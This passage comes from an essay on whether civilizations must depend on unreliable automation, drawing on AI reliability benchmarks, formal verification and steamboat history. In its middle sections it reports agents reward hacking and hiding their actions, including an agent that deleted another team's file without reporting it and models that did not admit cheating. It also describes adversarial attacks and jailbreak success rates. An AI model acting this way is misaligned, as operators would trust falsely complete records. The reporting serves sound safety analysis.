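Machines could still make more decisions about the same dam without adding much exposure. A controller that adjusts a floodgate every second makes 60 times as many decisions as one that adjusts it every minute, but if each adjustment can correct the one before, the town downstream is not 60 times more likely to flood. Exposure depends on the number of chances to do irreversible harm, which is limited for existing infrastructure. The objection is weaker for a society that keeps building new kinds of dangerous facility, since each kind starts with its own unproven controllers.

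History also includes cases where safety improved as fast as exposure grew, or faster. In Cohen and Einav's data, American road deaths per mile fell between 1983 and 1997, but people drove more, so total deaths stayed near 40,000 a year with no clear trend. This matches the third row of the table on a smaller scale, although Americans had many reasons to drive more besides safer roads. In commercial aviation, deaths fell despite far more flights. Rasmussen also observes that mature societies accept large accidents much less often than small ones. They evidently hold a nuclear plant to a stricter standard than a building site, so they may most strongly resist the pressure to use up safety margins where failure would be worst.

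### A condition instead of a stage

If people did use up every gain, the phase would never end, and civilizations would not pass through it. Individual functions might still become safe, as lifts and railway signals did, while new ones came into wide use before they were reliable. The universal claim would then be that civilizations everywhere live with unreliable automation for as long as they last. Rasmussen's pressures could well exist elsewhere, because any society with limited resources has a reason to save resources and effort. Whether its members would do so at the expense of safety depends on who bears the harm and how well they can see the boundary.

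Making the phase permanent changes the lethal claim even more. A brief phase has to be extremely deadly to explain why no civilization has visibly spread through space, but a permanent one could do so with a low annual risk. Suppose that unreliable automation gives every surviving civilization a one in 1,000 chance each year of a failure that ends it. About 90% survive the first century and 37% the first thousand years. After about 14,000 years, fewer than one in a million are left, and crossing the galaxy would take far longer than that.

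This result holds only if the hazard rate never falls. If it starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the chance of ruin over all future time is only about 13%. To keep the rate constant, people would have to offset every gain in safety by taking more risk, and continue for thousands of years, even after terrible accidents. Cook and Rasmussen report that organisations usually tighten their limits after a painful and public accident, at least until a long quiet period tempts them to relax again.

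## Whether AI systems become more reliable as they become more capable

Each of the four positions depends on how reliability changes as machines become more capable. Over a year or two, slow improvement can look similar to no improvement, but only slow improvement ever reaches the safety threshold.

### Five tries at every task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from early-2024 models such as Claude 3 Haiku to 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to search the web, handle files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds.

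Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. After each task they asked the model how confident it was that it had succeeded. They then used a separate AI model to check the record of the run for broken rules.

Suppose an airline's agent receives the same valid refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice. Its success rate, *p*, is 0.6, so the researchers' consistency formula gives it a score of (2*p* − 1)² = 0.2² = 0.04.

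| Successes in five tries | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

If two agents both succeed 60% of the time overall, one that always solves the same three out of five tasks gets a consistency score of 1, while one that solves every task on three out of five tries scores 0.04. With only five tries per task, the score tends to overstate an erratic agent's consistency. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it will sometimes succeed or fail on all five tries by chance, and its average score will be 0.2.

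Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months between the oldest and newest models, while the separate measures of reliability moved at very different speeds.

| What Rabanser and colleagues measured | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|
| Same result on every try | little improvement, still low |
| Coping with faulty tools and changed formats | most models already near the top of the scale |
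| Coping with reworded instructions | modest improvement, wide differences between models |
| Confidence that matches the average success rate | clearly better |
| More confidence in successes than in failures | better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Keeping to the rules | clearly better |

A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. An operator who wants a person to check only the doubtful cases needs a model whose confidence is lower when it is about to fail. On GAIA, the newer models had become better at estimating their overall failure rate but no better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

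The clearest improvement was in following rules, such as verifying a customer's identity before opening an account. Each company's most capable models broke the fewest rules, and most of the remaining violations were minor. The most common were wrong charges and refunds. This supports the view that systems become more reliable as a result of becoming more capable. But Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for compliance and calibration, although the companies' secrecy about training makes this hard to confirm. If they are right, a civilization with less reason to train for these qualities might develop capable systems that lack them.

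### Why a better model can be less consistent

Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and more compliant than smaller ones, but they were often equally or less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between attempts.

A model can also become less consistent because it is partway to mastering a task it almost always failed before. Under the formula, if its chance of success rises from 5% to 50% and then to 95%, its consistency score falls from 0.81 to 0 and then returns to 0.81. Rabanser and colleagues saw signs of this on GAIA's hardest tasks, where some models scored higher for consistency, probably because they failed so regularly.

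On this reading, low consistency is a stage in learning each task that ends when the model masters it. But a model that keeps taking on harder tasks will always have some it has only partly learned. Its consistency in actual use depends on whether people give it tasks it has mastered or tasks it has only begun to manage.

The figures don't show whether consistency is improving slowly or not at all. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The researchers' version of τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so each one counts for nearly 4% of the score, and random variation could easily hide a real gain of a few points. The researchers also ran each set of tasks with only one design of agent software, and different software might have made the same models more consistent. The results show real progress in calibration and compliance, but for consistency and for agents' ability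 to spot their own failures on open-ended tasks, they are compatible with either a long lag or no progress.

### Wrong the same way, or differently each time

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is erratic by splitting it into bias and variance. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. The two add up:

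error = bias² + variance

If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 9. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9 and its mean squared error is also 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the model that always answers 13 and 1 for the model that alternates.

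For multiple-choice questions, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to each option instead of single numbers. They sampled at least 30 answers to most questions, on tests of scientific reasoning, general knowledge, programming and safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and well behind the best models of late 2026.

In every setting, errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty might explain this, since harder questions take longer, so the researchers divided each model's answers to the same question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer answers were much more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter ones.

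This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes erratic mistakes, since a model may reason for longer because it has already gone wrong. When the researchers instead gave models a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Even so, the pattern matters for critical functions, many of which require long chains of decisions. Developers are building agents for longer tasks, where failures are hardest to predict.

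### The effect of size depends on the experiment

Larger models were more coherent in some of Hägele and colleagues' experiments and less coherent in others. The researchers gave general-knowledge questions to Qwen3 models of increasing size, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

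In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models came closer to that point, but their remaining error was more erratic. In a survey the researchers also report, one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Because the survey measured opinions, it adds little to the experiments.

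Total error fell as the Qwen3 models grew, even where incoherence rose, and it fell fastest on the hardest questions. If making a model ten times larger divides its squared bias by four and its variance by two, for example, total error falls but incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, rises.

| Model size | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
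| 10 times larger | 15 | 20 | 35 | 57% |
| 100 times larger | 3.75 | 10 | 13.75 | 73% |

The largest model in this example has a quarter of the smallest one's variance, so it is more consistent in absolute terms, even though its remaining mistakes are mostly erratic. The study therefore counts against the idea that size alone will eliminate erratic failure, but it suggests that reliability still improves, though more slowly than capability.

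Averaging can remove erratic mistakes. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to each question in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the middle row of the table, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 20 to 2 and the total error from 35 to 17. The bias would remain because every copy makes the same mistake, like three voting checkers that share a fault.

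Averaging works better for answers than for actions. A grid controller could generate ten proposals for a switching operation and carry out the most common one. But carrying out a day of operations changes the grid, so the controller cannot repeat that day ten times and average the results. Hägele and colleagues point out that errors usually accumulate over a sequence of actions unless something corrects them along the way.

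The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. One would expect such accidents in a phase of unreliable automation. But the tests had clear right answers. The researchers also raise the possibility that if developers train a model to pursue the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to make up most of its total error as its inconsistent errors shrink.

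### Easy questions

Hard tests do not show whether models have become dependable at what they already do well. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

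The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a question family. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The stricter score matters more to someone who depends on the model every day, but it counts the same mistakes and isn't evidence of an additional defect.

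The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 failed it at least once in four tries, so the scores understate how well models do on easy questions in general. A person tested this way might also score below 100%, because most people can do the tasks but may not get them right every time.

All 12 models in the sample got at least 98.5% of the families right when they were allowed several tries and only the best counted. Their strict scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A model's ability to do a task at least once therefore barely predicted whether it would do the task every time, which contradicts the strongest version of the claim that competence brings robustness.

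The models that did best on single tries also had high strict scores, and the model with the highest strict score was one of the most capable available. The comparison covers only one point in time, so it can't show how fast reliability is improving. But such large differences between models mean that some developers have found ways to raise reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it doesn't improve at all.

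The remaining mistakes were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols. A hospital or a railway could therefore avoid using models for tasks that depend on reading an image correctly every time. Failures spread evenly over everything a model does would be much harder to plan around.

### Agents that cheat

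An AI can also find a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. The work goes undone, but the operator's records show it as done. An operator who uses those records to decide when to trust the system will trust it too soon.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

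Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

These results show that a very capable model can rarely cheat, but not that its capability is the reason. Gray Swan reported cheating rates of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, two Google models released six days apart. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, cheated less often than Claude Fable 5.2. The developer's methods seem to matter at least as much as the model's ability. A capable model may also cheat less because it can do more of the work properly, or it may cheat in ways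 that testers are slower to notice.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July on an earlier test, in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. This doesn't show that cheating was more frequent than in the later test, because a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has about an 80% chance of cheating at least once in 200 runs. The two tests also used different models and tasks, so they don't establish that cheating declined between July and December.

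Gray Swan's tasks are ordinary and don't involve power grids or weapons. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the argument that small-scale cheating is a warning about work where more is at stake. Some support comes from an August 2026 Anthropic study, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Nobody has measured how far a rate from 25 scenarios carries over to the control room of a power station.

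### When someone wants the machine to fail

None of the tests so far includes an opponent. Unlike a storm, an attacker searches for the grid controller's weakest point, and one rare weakness is enough if the attacker can find it again at will. Average performance is therefore a particularly poor guide to how well a system withstands deliberate attack, known as adversarial robustness.

The classic demonstration that a highly capable system can still be unreliable comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games by using odd strategies that led KataGo into blunders, rather than by playing Go well. The same strategies worked against other superhuman programs, which makes the weakness a common-cause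 failure. Human experts also learned to win with these strategies without a computer's help.

Go programs had been superhuman for years by then, but their skill had not made them robust to adversarial attacks. Robustness was also hard to add afterwards. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three kinds of defence. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained opponent.

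Someone who thinks more capable systems are more reliable could reply that KataGo is superhuman only in a narrow sense. It can't notice that its opponent is playing strangely, whereas a general reasoner might. Two studies tested versions of this reply on language models. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba et al., 2025) examined what happened when OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned for longer while under attack. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell toward zero as reasoning increased, even though the models had not been trained against those attacks. Important exceptions included some cases where the instructions were ambiguous about what the model should refuse.

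*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2025) found that larger models were not consistently more robust to attacks unless developers had trained them to be, though larger models did learn more from each example of an attack. Attackers succeeded more often when they used more computing power, and in the models studied, they benefited more from additional computing power than defenders did. The researchers thought defenders might gain the advantage in the long run if models kept growing.

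So extra reasoning supports the competence argument, while size supports it only when combined with deliberate training. In Go, the results so far contradict it. Defences also tend to be weaker than they first appear. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested a dozen published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original reports had usually claimed that almost no attacks succeeded.

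Newer models are harder to break, but some attacks still succeed. Gray Swan pays members of the public to attack AI models. In a November 2026 competition, the success rate of attacks ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about six to have an even chance of breaking the weakest model and about 231 for the strongest. This difference matters much less to an attacker who can automate the attempts than to one typing them by hand.

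In practice, the attempts are far from independent. Across 26 models, Gray Swan counted 4,508 participants and 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If everyone had the same 2.8% chance on every attempt, nearly anyone who made that many would have succeeded many times, but only 1,179 participants ever did. Some of the others may have made only a few attempts, but the 1,179 averaged about 133 successes each, which suggests that skill matters a great deal. A model that resists the average attacker may therefore offer much less protection against a skilled one, and a hostile state attacking a power grid would use skilled attackers.

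## Whether rare failures can be ruled out before a system is used

Gray Swan's testers could report that one agent cheats in 0.8% of runs because they saw it cheat. They could not have measured a failure that happens once in a thousand years of operation. If no method can rule out such failures in advance, every civilization that automates a critical function has to discover them while relying on the machine. Otherwise, a civilization willing to wait can avoid the phase of unreliable automation.

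### What a clean test proves

Suppose a machine fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can reject any value of *p* that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest value they still have to allow for satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. If 3,000 patients take a new drug and none has liver failure, the 95% upper bound on the risk is one in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and warns that the rule can make these effects look more common than they are.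 The true rate may be far below the upper bound.

For critical systems on airliners, a common target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Such a strict target is reasonable because fleets fly so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure from a single type of system, and each aircraft has many such systems. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system meets the target, which would take one unit running day and night about 340,000 years.

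Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should expect. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of a further *s* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A thousand hours without a failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, and about one chance in a million of another billion. Anyone who expects better needs evidence from outside the test, such as the developers' record. That evidence helps only a little, because even if a method of writing software has succeeded ten times out of ten, its chance of succeeding next time is only 11/12 by the same reasoning.

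### Removing the faults one by one

Testers usually repair the faults they find, so a program should improve during testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment on six programs to calculate how long it would take to make each one fit for flight control. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults before the program was fit for flight control. Finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

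Testing reveals frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so gaining confidence in the repair by testing requires another long run.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, but a system that acts once a day handles far fewer in its lifetime, so a higher risk of failure on each input is acceptable. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. They thought few real-time systems would qualify, partly because slow systems tend to do more computing per input.

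These results limit what people can know about a machine, which may be more reliable than anyone can show. The American rule for airliners left software faults out of its one-in-a-billion target, and the industry's guidance set no such figure for software because no method could support one. Engineers followed good practice instead, and flying became safer even as airliners came to rely on software whose safety nobody had measured. A civilization that relies on such machines takes a risk it cannot measure, but the machines may turn out to be safe enough.

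### Eleven billion miles

Driverless cars pose the same problem with a lower target, since human drivers fail much more often than flight-control systems should. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and imagined 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
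|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

The first row applies the rule of three again. The test in the second row takes far longer because two similar rates are hard to tell apart. A company can therefore learn fairly quickly whether its cars injure people more often than human drivers do, but it can't learn as quickly whether they kill people more often.

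The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes during the test. Lorenzo Strigini states this assumption and defends the calculation's conclusion in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Strictly, the test must start over after every software update, and AI companies now replace their leading models every few months.

### A million copies in simulation

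Running more copies at once would shorten the test. Ten thousand units would finish 3 billion hours in 34 years, and a million would finish in four months. A million copies of a program could run in a simulator, though testing a million aircraft is out of the question. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. They think the main doubt then shifts to the simulator and to the method for deciding which of the program's answers are right.

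Suppose that a situation the simulator's designers never thought of arises in one real hour in 10 million, and that the machine fails in half of these situations. It then fails once every 20 million hours, which is 50 times the permitted rate, and no amount of simulation will reveal these failures. Sunlit clouds were such a situation for the Soviet warning system, and an attacker would look for others.

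Testers need far fewer hours of testing when they know which conditions are dangerous. If a grid controller is at risk only in severe storms, which occur during one hour in 10,000, then 300,000 simulated storm hours provide as much evidence as 3 billion ordinary hours. Mechanical engineers also test parts under heavier loads than the parts will bear in use. Littlewood and Strigini explain that overloading rarely works as a test for software, because software tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than when a measurable stress gets too high. Simulation can therefore rule out a failure only if someone has thought of what would cause it.

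### Starting small, with people standing by

A civilization could also introduce the machine gradually and keep people ready to take over. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

Human backup lowers the reliability that testers must verify in the machine. If the crew catches 99 failures in 100, the machine can be allowed to fail once every 10 million hours instead of once every billion. Testers then need 30 million hours without a failure, which a thousand units would complete in under three and a half years. British nuclear guidelines took a similar approach. According to Littlewood and Strigini, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needed other safeguards. By the rule of three, 30,000 realistic test demands without a failure would support that figure.

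Two such safeguards would fail together once in 100 million demands if their failures were independent. People are also an imperfect safeguard. Drivers in the IIHS study paid less attention after a month with partial automation, and a crew that never has to act will lose its skill.

A gradual introduction does not prevent failures either. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a machine that has run for a million hours without failing has only about one chance in a thousand of reaching a billion without a failure, if its record is the only evidence. The purpose of a gradual introduction is to find failures while few people depend on the machine. That works for faults frequent enough to appear in the early stages. A solar storm that comes once a century may arrive long after the rollout has finished and hit every controller at once.

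Human backup can therefore shorten or eliminate the phase of widespread but unreliable automation, provided that the people can do the machine's work. But it does so by delaying full reliance on the machine, and each year without a failure strengthens the case for removing the backup.

### Proof instead of testing

Testing samples a machine's behaviour, whereas a proof can cover all of it. A program that returns the larger of two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. A proof needs only two cases. If the first number is at least as large as the second, the program returns the first; otherwise, it returns the second. Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to real software. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and a computer checks every step of the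 proof that the program meets it.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls access to the processor and memory. Its specification describes every request that other programs can make and what the kernel may do in response. In 2009 the developers completed a proof that each step of the kernel's code, written in the language C, matches a step the specification allows. If the kernel starts in a correct state, it therefore stays in one, whatever requests other programs make. Later proofs showed that, in some versions, the machine code matches the C code and the kernel stops one program from altering another's data without permission.

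seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions on which the proof depends. The hardware must work as described. About 340 lines of low-level assembly code (in the version for ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing, so a program might still infer something about them from how long an operation takes.

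The seL4 project reports no functional defect in the kernel's 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. It has found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. Researchers used six years of processor time to test CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof, and found no errors in its verified core of the kind they had found in every other compiler they tested. Proof evidently removes the faults it covers, and the remaining failures come from the proof's assumptions.

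Until recently, proving code correct took too much work for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work for seL4, an operating system kernel, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

### What AI changes

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, 85 times the length of the seL4 proof, and was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude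 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirms a version of only 76,000 lines, posted within a week. So even very long proofs are now feasible, and nobody has to read or trust the work of the machine that wrote them. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* invites contributions from strangers because the checker rejects any that are wrong.

Software is a different sort of problem because it has many interlocking parts. In *Vero* (2026), Ye, Lou and colleagues gave AI agents 43 software projects, each with specifications that people had reviewed, and asked them to write both the code and the proofs within 90 minutes. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 projects. It proved 87% of the individual specifications, but those it failed to prove were mostly the hardest, and often concerned properties that a whole project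 had to preserve. Ten projects were not completed by any agent. Much stronger models have appeared since. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents rewrote existing programs to run faster and proved the new versions equivalent to the old. This removes the need to write a specification, but any mistakes in the old program carry over to the new one.

AI can also produce proofs that establish very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system for generating verified code. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs on one set of simple tasks, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a separately written specification, and 94.7% contained no statement of what the result should be. The earlier system's prompts didn't include a request for such a statement, so these figures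 are evidence more about what "verified" means than about the model's ability.

Even in the same researchers' own system, which ties every proof to a specification, between 11% and 15% of verified programs failed hidden tests. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative. Given 5, 3 and 7, a program that returns 0 meets the specification.

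### Whether the specification fits the world

Few machines have a specification as short and widely agreed on as the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met every specification. This was legitimate, because the specifications did not mention speed. A grid controller that reached the right decision a minute too late would be useless, but its designers might easily forget to specify a time limit.

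Other requirements are hard to state formally. Engineers could have proved that the Soviet warning software reported a launch whenever its sensors registered a certain pattern of light, but sunlit clouds would still have set it off. Its users wanted a report if and only if there were missiles, and no formula over sensor readings expresses that. Learned systems mostly do jobs with requirements like this.

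Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating the assumptions behind an argument as a separate source of risk. A cautious engineer supposes that the system fails whenever an assumption does, which gives

chance of failure ≤ chance of failure if the assumptions hold + chance that they do not

A perfect proof reduces the first term to zero but does not change the second. An engineer who is 99.9% sure of the assumptions cannot promise a chance of failure below one in 1,000. Reducing the second term to one in a billion requires evidence about the physical world, which brings back the original problem of testing. A proof still helps because a short list of assumptions about memory chips is much easier to examine than thousands of lines of code.

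David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this approach to advanced AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their scheme uses a world model that describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, so the model may include uncertainty.

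Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that the most worrying dangers involve systems too complex to model well. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require an extremely detailed model of the human body. Supporters can answer that a model can be crude if it errs on the side of caution. A dam controller does not need an exact forecast if it stays safe under any rainfall up to some extreme limit. This works when engineers can specify a worst case that the machine can guard against while remaining useful. Dickson's objection still holds for the effects of an arbitrary molecule or the intentions of a foreign army, because no such limit is available.

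### What could be proved safe first

The best candidates for formal verification have short specifications and a safe state to fall back on. Companies have started by verifying small components that many systems share. Lean (2026) describes a verified program that Amazon uses to add random noise to private data, as well as work to verify Microsoft's core cryptographic library.

| Function | What a proof could cover | What would remain uncertain |
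|---|---|---|
| Railway signals, emergency shutdown of a reactor | nearly all of the decision logic | sensors, brakes and valves |
| Operating systems, encryption | nearly all of the software | hardware faults, leaks through timing |
| Power grids, air traffic control | limits on what the controller may do | how a large network and its operators react |
| Missile warning, medical diagnosis, driving in traffic | the software around the learned model | whether the model has judged the situation correctly |

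A reactor's shutdown system is especially suitable because it acts rarely, so engineers can also test whether it meets the required failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini note that such a system can in principle be a few lines of code, whereas air traffic control runs on many interacting computers. For the third row, engineers could place a small verified checker between a learned controller and the equipment to block any command outside proved limits. This would prevent some disasters, but it could not guarantee that the power stays on, because the controller would still have to issue the right commands.

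A civilization could therefore automate the functions in the first two rows without first discovering most of their failures through use. For the last row, proof helps little and testing cannot find the rarest failures, so a civilization must either keep people who can do the work themselves or accept that some failures will appear only after it depends on the machine.

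## Whether people wait for reliability before they depend on a machine

People have not always waited for a machine to be reliable before depending on it. Americans put high-pressure boilers on passenger steamboats decades before anyone knew why boilers exploded. By contrast, two centuries later, an American company tested driverless cars for years before it sold rides in them to the public.

To compare such cases, we need to know when each machine came into wide use, how dangerous it was then, what made it safer and how long that took. We also need to know whether people depended on the machine or only used it. People depend on a machine when its failure would do serious harm before anyone could step in. Passengers who slept above a steamboat's boilers depended on them, while a weather forecaster who compares an AI's prediction with several others is only using the AI, because the forecaster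 can still ignore its prediction.

### Steam on the western rivers

James Watt's engines used low-pressure steam. High-pressure steam gets more power out of a smaller engine but strains the boiler much more, and Watt opposed it until he died in 1819. According to *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022), the first person to defy him successfully was Oliver Evans, an inventor in the United States, where Watt had little influence.

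Evans's high-pressure engine suited the Mississippi and Ohio rivers, where boats fought swift currents in shallow water and few people had the money or skill for elaborate machinery. By the mid-1830s, high-pressure engines had displaced the older kind on these rivers. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion*, gives pressures of 4 to 8 pounds per square inch for the older eastern engines, 50 to 125 for the first western ones, and more than 200 by the mid-1850s.

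The first deadly explosion happened in June 1816 aboard the steamboat *Washington*, on its trial run near Marietta, Ohio, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Estimates of the death toll differ. A steamboat captain's tally, which Bernhardt quotes, lists 233 explosions and 2,563 deaths between 1818 and 1848. The economist David Denault later counted 2,221 deaths for roughly the same period, and the historian Louis Hunter estimated 3,270 for 1816 to 1848.

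*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compares boiler explosions on the western rivers, year by year, with the distance that passengers and crew travelled.

| Period | Person-miles per year | Explosions per year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 90 million | 3.4 | 38 | 18 |
| 1848–52 | 1.7 billion | 13.8 | 8.1 | 180 |
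| 1853–60 | 2.6 billion | 5.9 | 2.3 | 72 |

Between the first two periods, the explosion rate per mile fell by nearly four fifths, halving about once a decade. But traffic grew nineteenfold, so boilers exploded four times as often. Each explosion also killed more people, 13 on average instead of 5, and deaths per year rose tenfold. For a generation, then, reliance on steamboats on the western rivers grew faster than their reliability, as we would expect if the argument for a permanent phase were right. After 1852 the number of explosions fell even though traffic kept growing.

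### Why boilers lagged behind engines

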